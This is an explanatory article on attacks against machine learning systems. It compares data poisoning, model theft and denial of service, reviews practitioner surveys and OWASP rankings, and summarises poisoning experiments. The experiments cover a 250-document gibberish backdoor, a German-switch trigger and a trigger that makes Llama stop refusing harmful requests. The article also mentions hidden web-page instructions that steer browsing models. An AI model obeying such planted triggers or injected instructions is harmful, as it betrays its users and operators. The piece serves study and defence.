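# Data poisoning, model theft and denial of service: how severe is each attack on machine learning?

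## What are data poisoning, model theft and denial of service?

Data poisoning, model theft and denial of service are three kinds of attack on machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Model theft means obtaining a model or its abilities without the owner's permission. Denial of service makes a system unavailable, too slow or too costly for its legitimate users. Each resembles an older kind of attack on computer systems, but machine learning opens new routes because developers train models on text written by strangers and then sell the public access to those models.

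Practitioners have often named poisoning as the attack they fear most. Whether they are right depends partly on who can access a model, at what stage of its life, and what that access lets them do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for these questions. It is the March 2025 edition of a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

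### From web crawl to paid service

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on a body of text. Programs called crawlers download web pages in bulk, and developers add other material. *Dolma* (2024) describes an openly published collection of three trillion English tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic sources. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.

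Developers process the raw crawl before training a model on it. *OLMo* (2024) lists six steps for preparing Dolma, the dataset used to train the open model OLMo: filtering by language, filtering by quality, filtering by content, removing duplicates, mixing the sources and cutting the text into tokens. An attacker who poisons data through the public web therefore has to write text that passes the filters.

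In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and the right hardware can run the model. Pretraining is the stage most open to poisoning, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or fill a website with text of their choosing.

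Some developers add a stage in between. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" stage that follows pretraining and uses 100 billion higher-quality tokens, including some synthetic mathematics text. An outsider's web page is presumably less likely to be included in such a selective mix, but if it is, it makes up a much larger share of the data.

Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Usually, people write example answers for the model to imitate, other people compare pairs of its answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to give answers like the ones people preferred. These datasets are small and costly. Zhang and colleagues judge that an attacker with direct access to them could do more than one who poisons the web, but that this access is harder to get because companies often check and curate the data by hand.

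Finally, the developer puts the model on servers and sells access, usually at a price per token, through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send text to the model and receive its answers. A customer can then attempt theft by collecting answers in bulk, and anyone who can reach the servers can attempt denial of service by overwhelming them. A thief can also try to steal the weights before launch, because developers save copies of them during training. After launch, the company may train its next model on users' conversations and ratings.

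A spam filter is a small example of the same loop. A mail provider might train a filter on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, retrain it every night on the latest reports, and run it on all incoming mail. Every user would then also supply training data. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a similar case in which users of an image-sharing site may be able to shift the moderation model by reporting harmless pictures as violent, without touching its code.

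### What a poisoner can aim for

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters, from 2008, in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the filter's algorithm and training data, which is a generous assumption. Such attacks also tend to be noticed, because they lower the accuracy figures that operators already watch.

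An attacker who wants targeted errors tries to cause wrong results on a few chosen inputs and normal results elsewhere. For example, a business might have dozens of accounts report a competitor's newsletter as spam. In language models, Zhang and colleagues tested what they call belief manipulation, which trains a model to prefer one brand of printer over another or to get a chosen fact wrong. This requires no special input, so the error reaches every user who asks about the subject.

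A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. An attacker could try the same on the spam filter by sending messages with an odd phrase to his own accounts and marking them as legitimate, hoping the phrase will later get real spam past the filter. In a language model, the trigger might make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simpler backdoor with 250 documents.

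Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally for testers who do not know the trigger. They also require more from the attacker, who has to influence the training data and later get the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoors among attacks on predictive systems because they require both kinds of control.

Two related attacks are often called data poisoning, though neither is in the strict sense. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the weights directly, for instance by publishing a tampered model for others to download. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a trained model reads while in use. Some researchers call this "knowledge base poisoning" when the document is in a database that the model consults. The difference affects how the damage can be repaired. Removing a malicious page from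 the database ends its influence, but removing a poisoned document from a training set doesn't change weights that were already trained on it.

### Three forms of model theft

Model extraction recovers a model's parameters (its weights), or its exact behaviour, from its answers to queries. Researchers first did this to online services that ran fairly simple models. They have recovered only parts of large language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered one layer and some internal dimensions of commercial models through their APIs.

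Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model has different weights and may have a different design, but it gains much of the original's ability. Developers routinely and lawfully distil their own models. Distillation becomes illicit when it breaks the terms set by the original model's owner, as several AI companies have publicly accused rivals of doing.

Weight theft means copying the file that holds the model's weights. The thief doesn't have to query the model or train a copy, and gets the whole model, including any abilities the owner had blocked in the public version.

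In the mail example, a rival provider might send the filter many thousands of test messages and train its own filter on the verdicts, or an employee might leave with the model file. A spammer might also want a good copy, so that he can test and rewrite his messages until they pass, without sending the failed attempts to the real filter. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since many attacks work better when the attacker knows the weights.

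### Denial of service and its second meaning

The familiar form of denial of service is the request flood, in which many hijacked machines send traffic until the servers cannot keep up. The attacker may also have a goal other than stopping the service. The Carnegie Mellon chapter describes a user who uploads masses of images so that the moderation system falls behind and forbidden pictures stay online longer.

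An attacker can get the same effect with fewer requests by sending inputs that take a lot of computation to answer. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the energy and time a language model spends on an answer grow roughly in line with its length, so an attacker looks for prompts that keep the model writing. Asking directly for very long outputs did not work well. When Gao, Pang and colleagues sent 125 such requests to seven models, the average answer stayed under 2,000 tokens. Misspellings and strings of meaningless characters had worked better in earlier research. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a hidden instruction in a web page can also make a browsing model do a long, useless task before it answers its user.

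The third form is damage to infrastructure. Attackers use physical sabotage or intrusion against the servers, power supply, cooling or network connections that a service depends on.

In papers on data poisoning, "denial of service" can have a different meaning. Zhang and colleagues used the term for a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish when a trigger appears in the prompt, and Souly and colleagues reused both the attack and the name. In these experiments no server slows down, and users whose prompts lack the trigger notice nothing. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a defensive use, in which publishers place the trigger on their own pages so that a model cannot exploit text it retrieves from them. Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish attack largely because they could measure it during pretraining without further fine-tuning. Their finding that 250 documents suffice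 for a "denial-of-service attack" is therefore about backdoors and is not evidence that 250 documents can take a chatbot offline.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Vassilev and colleagues follow security engineers in sorting attacks by the property the attacker violates. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker. A privacy compromise, their term for a breach of confidentiality, gives the attacker restricted information, including a model's weights or design. In an availability breakdown, other users lose timely and reliable access to the system. At first sight, poisoning is an attack on integrity, model theft on confidentiality, and denial of service on availability.

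Data poisoning can also cause denial of service. Vassilev and colleagues class poisoning that degrades a model's general performance as an availability attack, because a filter too inaccurate to use is effectively unavailable. Gao and colleagues used poisoning to cause denial of service in the ordinary sense. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model to their own data, they trained GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which contained an extremely long, repetitive answer. This cost less than one dollar. Requests to repeat a phrase then produced answers that ran to the maximum of 16,384 tokens, compared with an average of about 490 after training on ten clean examples. The quality of ordinary answers did not change. The practical threat is smaller than it may appear, because the customer had spoiled only his own copy of the model. Other people would be affected only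 if they used that copy or shared the hardware it ran on.

Data poisoning can also breach confidentiality. Another backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested makes a model repeat its entire prompt when the trigger appears. That prompt may contain a company's private instructions or customer data.

The taxonomy also omits much that matters for severity. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity. This excludes request floods, sabotage of data centres and burglars copying the weights, even though a burglar who copies the weights takes the entire model. Their index of attacks has no separate entry for distillation. The index calls for some caution, because NIST's publication page for the taxonomy lists an error on the page where the index begins, to be corrected in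 a later revision. Because poisoning has several entries, a ranking based on the taxonomy alone would give it more prominence than its likely damage may deserve.

### Who is in a position to attack?

In most cases, the attacker has one of five kinds of access, which differ mainly in whether they can write to the training data, query the trained model, or reach the machines and files behind it.

| Position | Data poisoning | Model theft | Denial of service |
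|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Web text that a crawler may collect | Very little without an account | Floods; physical sabotage; hidden instructions on web pages |
| Customer | Conversations and ratings, if the provider trains on them; a fine-tuned copy | Extraction; illicit distillation | Floods; expensive inputs |
| Data contractor | Example answers, labels and comparisons for post-training | Little, unless the job includes wider access | General degradation through bad data |
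| Insider | Any training data within reach, and the training code | Weight theft | Shutdown or sabotage from within |
| Intruder | Whatever the hijacked account can change | Weight theft, if the break-in reaches the file | Shutdown, deletion or sabotage |

These roles can overlap or change. Anyone with an email address can become a customer of a chatbot that offers free accounts, and every user of the mail service is both a customer and a data supplier. An intruder starts with no access but, if the defences are poor, ends up with the powers of an insider.

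The contractor's position is the hardest to judge. Companies often buy post-training data from outside firms. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a firm, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning the web. A contractor's examples go into a small dataset that directly shapes the model's behavior. But reviewers also see those examples, and the contractor, unlike an anonymous author of web pages, is identifiable and under contract.

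## Who ranked poisoning first, and how can severity be compared?

The claim that practitioners fear data poisoning most comes largely from one set of interviews, which Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). They interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of the machine learning models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They asked which of eleven listed attacks would affect the organisation most, and each organisation could pick only one.

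| Attack | What the attacker does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by sending it queries | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Delivers a model with a hidden trigger | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
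| Adversarial examples | Alters an input so that a trained model misreads it | 2 |

Nobody chose any of the other five attacks, which included tampering with models that other companies reuse and exploiting ordinary bugs in machine learning software.

### What the interviews measured

Poisoning came first with ten answers, about a third of the total. Model stealing received six, so the two would have tied if two organisations had switched from poisoning to model stealing. The result also depends on how the attacks are grouped. Counting backdoored models as poisoning would add four answers and bring its share to about half. Model inversion and membership inference, which both expose private data, received seven answers together, one more than model stealing. Kumar and colleagues wrote that organisations cared most about attacks that could lead to a breach of privacy, which is hard to reconcile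 with their count.

The answers add up to 29, although 28 organisations had one choice each. The paper's breakdown of organisations by type also adds up to 29, while its breakdowns by size and by machine learning tools add up to 28. Kumar and colleagues may have counted one organisation twice. Removing any one answer would still leave poisoning in first place, but the sample is small.

More seriously, denial of service was not on the list. The eleven attacks came from an earlier taxonomy that Kumar had also helped write. Like NIST's, it leaves out request floods. Nobody in these interviews therefore ranked poisoning above denial of service. The model-stealing option covered only copying through queries, so an organisation worried mainly about weight theft had no obvious option to choose.

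The interviewers also asked about the effect of an attack but not its likelihood, although Kumar and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that risk depends on both. One security analyst told them that the organisation's main threats were malware and spearphishing (fraudulent email aimed at a chosen person), and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". An organisation could name poisoning as the attack that would hurt it most and still expect never to suffer it.

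Only five of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have attracted attention because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users manipulated it. A financial technology firm mentioned Tay when it explained its worry about bad recommendations. Tay may have made poisoning easier to imagine, but its fame doesn't make poisoning more likely or more harmful.

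The paper acknowledges that its sample included no startups, leaned heavily towards fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government, and consisted mostly of organisations with headquarters in the United States or Europe. Only two organisations built their systems from scratch, while the others used standard toolkits or rented machine learning as a service. Their answers are evidence about companies that used fairly conventional models in or before 2020, and may not apply to a developer that trains a large language model on trillions of tokens of web text.

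### Microsoft's threat-modelling guidance

Microsoft employees put poisoning first before the interviews appeared. Their guide to security reviews for Microsoft's engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), contains the best support for the ranking: "The greatest security threat in machine learning today is data poisoning". "Today" refers to November 2019, almost seven years ago.

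Marshall and colleagues ranked poisoning first because engineers had no standard ways to detect or reduce it and depended on public datasets that nobody had checked. These reasons concern how exposed a system is and how long an attack might go unnoticed, not how much damage it does. The guide does not compare the damage from poisoning with the damage from theft or denial of service.

The same guide rates the severity of each attack separately, and these ratings give less support for the claim. Poisoning that causes errors chosen by the attacker is "Critical", the guide's highest rating, but it shares that rating with backdoored models, attacks on the supply chain of reused models, and altered inputs that force a particular mistake. Poisoning that only spoils a dataset is "Important", one step lower. Model stealing is "Important" when the model has a security function and "Moderate" otherwise.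 Marshall and colleagues also say that attackers still found it easier to break into the ordinary software underneath a model than to attack the learning itself.

The guide and the interviews are not independent evidence, because Marshall and Kumar worked on both and both used the same taxonomy of eleven attacks. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) then publicised the interviews alongside a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Gartner's figure combines all three, so it doesn't support ranking them.

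Later retellings made the finding sound broader. In Dark Reading's *Companies Must Assess Threats to AI & ML Systems in 2022*, Kumar said that most organisations worried about adversaries poisoning or corrupting their data. The 2020 interviews cannot establish this, because they recorded only one choice per organisation and most organisations chose something other than poisoning. It may still be true, since a company can worry about several attacks at once.

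### A survey of 139 practitioners

A larger survey appeared to confirm the ranking. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 people, mostly machine learning engineers, researchers and data scientists. They recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities. The participants' organisations were in at least 26 countries, although most were in the United States and Europe.

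Participants read short descriptions of six attacks, one of them made up, and rated how relevant each was to their work. Grosse and colleagues included the made-up attack to see whether people would take anything seriously. The average score was 2.37 for poisoning, 1.99 for adversarial examples, 1.76 for backdoors, 1.71 each for membership inference and model stealing, and 0.26 for the made-up attack. In their main text, Grosse and colleagues say they confirm Kumar's finding.

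Their appendix gives a reason to doubt this. Everyone saw the attacks in the same order, with poisoning first and model stealing last, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants grew tired. The averages are consistent with that, since they never rise from one question to the next, apart from the made-up attack. The researchers also assigned numbers to replies that contained no rating. Some of these numbers must have been negative, because women's average for the made-up attack was below zero. A low score for model stealing may therefore come partly from people who gave no rating, as well as from people who thought the attack irrelevant.

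An earlier question in the survey is better evidence, because participants answered it before they had read about any attack. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. Poisoning came up seven times, adversarial examples three times and model stealing once. Another seven answers concerned protecting intellectual property, which could include a model. Ordinary concerns were much more common, with 35 mentions of general computer security, such as access control, and 52 of data problems, such as leaks and the difficulty of sharing records safely. So poisoning seems to come to mind more readily than other attacks on machine learning, though few people think of any of them unprompted.

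Familiarity may explain part of this. The 40 participants who had studied attacks on machine learning rated every real attack as more relevant than the other participants did. On average, they rated poisoning 2.88, compared with 2.17 among the rest, and model stealing 2.35, compared with 1.44. They may have understood the danger better, or people who already worried about it may have been more likely to take a course. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

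Twenty-four of the 139 participants (17.3%) said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems, but most of their descriptions were vague or turned out to concern data breaches and other conventional attacks. Five described attacks on machine learning. Three of these involved adversarial inputs, though two of the three participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. The other two involved poisoning. One participant wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other described a partner company's employees who labelled training data, feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work. These employees had the same access as the data contractor and needed no technical skill.

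Two cases among 139 people are too few to estimate how often poisoning happens, but they suggest that it is uncommon or that victims seldom notice it. About half of the participants rated their own risk of an attack in the next twelve months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

The reasons people gave are perhaps more useful than the scores. Those who worried about model stealing often mentioned money. Eight cited the loss of intellectual property, five a competitor's profit and four a direct financial loss. Those who worried about poisoning more often mentioned how well the model would perform or whether the attack suited their application, and only three mentioned financial loss. Those who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. The survey had no question on denial of service, so it doesn't rank all three attacks either.

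### OWASP's 2026 list

A broader, current ranking places data and model poisoning fifth. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks for developers. OWASP released a new edition of its list for applications that use large language models in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) and weaknesses in the supply chain.

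"Unbounded consumption", sixth on OWASP's list, covers applications that let people run a model without adequate limits. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an attacker can exploit this to disrupt the service, run up its costs or clone the model. OWASP puts denial of service and one kind of model theft in a single entry. That makes sense for a developer, because limiting each customer's queries helps against both, but the list therefore cannot show which of the two is worse.

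Poisoning has moved down one place in each of the last two editions of the OWASP list. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* compares the earlier versions, in which training data poisoning ranked third and then fell to fourth under the name data and model poisoning. Denial of service was fourth in the older version, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth in 2025 to sixth in 2026. These changes in rank are weak evidence of changes in severity because OWASP has redrawn the categories between editions, and its poisoning entry now includes tampering with models and with fine-tuning.

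The criteria have also changed. The 2025 edition listed risks "in order of criticality", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. For 2026, OWASP based three-quarters of the result on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on recorded incidents, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which produces the list, describes the new method as a test of expert opinion against events.

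The practitioner vote and the incident record sometimes disagreed sharply. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP argues that companies work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any fear that the record doesn't support. Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other programs act on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record.

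Public vulnerability databases are also a poor source on these attacks because they mainly record software flaws. A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model would probably complain to its lawyers or the press, and undiscovered poisoning cannot appear in any database. The list is also for people who build applications, most of whom use a model that somebody else trained. Poisoned web text reaches them through the model's supplier, which has to decide whether to discard the model.

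### A formula for expected loss

These rankings mix several quantities. Kumar's question concerned the damage from a successful attack, while OWASP's incident record says more about how often something goes wrong. Marshall's reasons concerned exposure and detection. A fair comparison needs all of these in the same unit, and money is the most convenient one. Grosse and colleagues note that international standards for information security already ask assessors to consider both the likelihood of a threat and its impact. The following formula does the same, but divides the impact into parts:

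expected loss = p × (h × t + r + q)

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds within a set period, such as a year, h is the harm per day during the attack, and t is the number of days until it stops. The recovery cost, r, might include finding the poisoned data and retraining the model. The permanent loss, q, is whatever the victim cannot get back by repairing the system, such as a lead over a competitor.

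Suppose a company sells access to a language model. All the figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Attack | p | h | t | r | q | Loss if the attack succeeds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 0.02 | $1m | 90 days | $60m | $0 | $150m | $3m |
| Model theft | 0.5 | $0 | – | $0 | $8m | $8m | $4m |
| Denial of service | 0.9 | $5m | 0.5 days | $0 | $0 | $2.5m | $2.25m |

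In this example, poisoning costs $1 million a day for 90 days plus $60 million for recovery, a total of $150 million. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $3 million. Theft causes a permanent loss of only $8 million, but it is far more likely, so its expected loss is $4 million. Denial of service almost always succeeds and does the most harm per day, but it ends after twelve hours.

Theft therefore ranks first by expected loss. But if this company were asked which attack would affect it most, as Kumar and colleagues asked the companies they interviewed, it could correctly answer poisoning, because a successful poisoning would cost almost 19 times as much as a theft. The interview answers can differ from a ranking by expected loss, and both can be right.

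The ranking is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the poisoning goes unnoticed for 180 days, the loss from a successful attack rises to $240 million and the expected loss to $4.8 million, which puts poisoning first. Poisoning overtakes theft at 140 days, or at 90 days if its chance of success rises from 2% to about 2.7%. Both the chance of success and the time to discovery are difficult to observe, and victims report poisoning so rarely that evidence is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 2% from 2.7%. Denial of service would overtake theft if the outage lasted more than about 21 hours.

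### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts each attack once, but some attacks recur. An attacker can try to knock a service offline repeatedly but gains little by stealing the same model twice. If the company in the example faced two denial-of-service attempts a year, each with the same chance of success, the expected loss from them would double to $4.5 million and exceed that from theft. For repeated attacks, p should be the expected number of successes in the period, which can be greater than one.

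Assuming a constant harm per day is another simplification. A backdoor may do nothing for months, then cause all its damage in one afternoon when the attacker uses the trigger. Multiplying h by t can still give the right total if h is an average, but finding the backdoor a week before that afternoon would prevent all the damage, not just a week's share. Defence costs are also missing. A company may have a low p because it spends heavily on protection, and that spending is part of the threat's cost.

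More important, the example includes only the company's own losses. If a backdoored model helps a criminal defraud customers, the customers may bear most of the harm. Suppose they lost another $100 million and the company did not compensate them. The company's expected loss from poisoning would still be $3 million, but the expected loss to everyone would be $5 million, more than for theft. Theft can also harm third parties if the thief removes a model's safeguards and sells it to people who want to misuse it, and an outage can hurt a hospital or business that relies on the service. A government comparing the attacks should count all of these losses, including those the company has no financial reason to consider.

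Expected loss can mislead when a catastrophe is rare. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $4 billion has an expected loss of $4 million, the same as theft in the table. The two are equal by this measure even though most companies could survive losing $8 million and a $4 billion loss would destroy many of them. The figure is also unreliable, because nobody can check a one-in-a-thousand probability against a few years of incidents. If the true chance were one in a hundred, the expected loss would be $40 million, well above everything else in the example. A comparison of severity should therefore give the worst plausible loss alongside the expected one.

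## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

A poisoning attack's chance of success depends partly on how much data the attacker has to supply. Until October 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually stated this amount as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data.

Measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set made sense for older classifiers. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker tried to make the filter treat ordinary words as signs of spam. A simple filter scores a word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose the word "meeting" appears in 1,000 legitimate messages. An attacker who sends 1,000 spam messages containing the word makes it equally common in both. If the filter learns from ten times as much legitimate mail, the attacker needs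 10,000 messages.

By this reasoning, large language models looked fairly safe, because developers train them on more data. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, developers use about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data would require about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one. For a dataset the size of Dolma, with three trillion tokens, it would require about 1.8 million.

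Nobody had properly tested this reasoning on language models. Souly and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of data. A rate of 0.1% therefore always meant the same number of poisoned documents, so the results could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that number, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.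 For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly twice the length expected from this method, presumably because the models' tokenizer split the random text into smaller pieces.

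To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave token i before seeing it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text has much lower perplexity than random text. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse.

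The attack failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The largest model learned the backdoor even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoning the largest model's data at the older rate of 0.1% would have taken about 620 times as many documents.

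The number of poisoned documents needed varied somewhat, and the larger models were easier to poison than the smallest. According to charts published with Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the other three. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed about 150 to 250. With 500 documents, the increase in perplexity was similar in all four models.

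Perplexity is a convenient but limited measure of this backdoor. The average over 300 excerpts shows that the trigger had a large effect, but not the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Switching to German and ignoring refusals

Gibberish is also a crude behaviour, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a more precise backdoor, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started with a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its training. They then resumed training with poisoned text mixed in at different densities and intervals. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

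The exception was poison concentrated in a few batches. A training program processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into a batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate adjustments, so fifty examples in one batch have less effect than fifty spread over many. In a further test with batches that contained only poison, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at Pythia's batch size of 1,024. The number was about the same whether the model had completed a quarter of its training, half of it or nearly all. An attacker on the web would seldom have many documents in the same batch, but the result shows that 250 is not a universal threshold.

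The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request ended with three made-up Latin words. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

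Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data and that small changes to the data would produce different ones, so the formula should not be treated as a law.

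They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so the amount of clean data hardly matters. But the number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the requirement from 20 examples to 90. An outside attacker would not know which settings the developer chose and would have to supply extra poisoned examples to be safe.

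### Clean training weakens a backdoor

The order of the data matters too. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. It had worked almost perfectly in every model before this extra training, but how fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and did not try to explain the differences.

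The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. If the poisoned examples all came at the beginning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. Poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were 100 or more, but 20 were too few. Yet 20 at the beginning had been enough to leave a backdoor that survived a smaller amount of clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this difference. Poison at the end was much less effective when they lowered the learning rate gradually during training, as developers commonly do.

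The experiment with 250 documents spread the poison throughout training, so the models received new poisoned examples until the end. This reasonably approximates training on a shuffled web crawl, but is less representative of training on web text first and a smaller, selected dataset later, as the makers of Olmo 3 did. An attacker whose documents all fell in the earlier stage might need more than 250, and the backdoor would also have to survive post-training.

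### Why the number might stay nearly constant

The most likely reason is that no legitimate data counteracts the attacker's examples of a rare trigger. In the spam example, the attacker had to outweigh every legitimate message that contained the word "meeting". If he instead uses a nonsense word that appears in no legitimate mail, a single spam message containing it is the filter's only evidence about that word, and adding a million ordinary messages would not change that. Similarly, in a web crawl of hundreds of billions of tokens, the attacker's documents might be the only ones that show a model what to write after the trigger.

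Clean text has some effect on backdoors, since further clean training weakened them. Each update on clean text presumably changes the weights that hold the backdoor a little. Larger models train on more clean text, so their backdoors should weaken more. But larger models also learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the two effects may roughly cancel out. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began producing gibberish earlier, which fits this suggestion. No experiment has separated the two effects, so they might not keep cancelling out in much larger models.

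### When the share still matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has no such advantage, because all the clean text works against him. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this general damage. They compared a poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

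Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Here ε is the poisoning rate. In their experiments, the damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a

C scales the damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate falls. Halving the rate halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training moves a model towards the parameters that minimise its error on clean text. A little poison shifts the model away from them by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error increases with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the error depends smoothly on the poisoning rate. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, so they looked for something that would make this relationship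 non-smooth.

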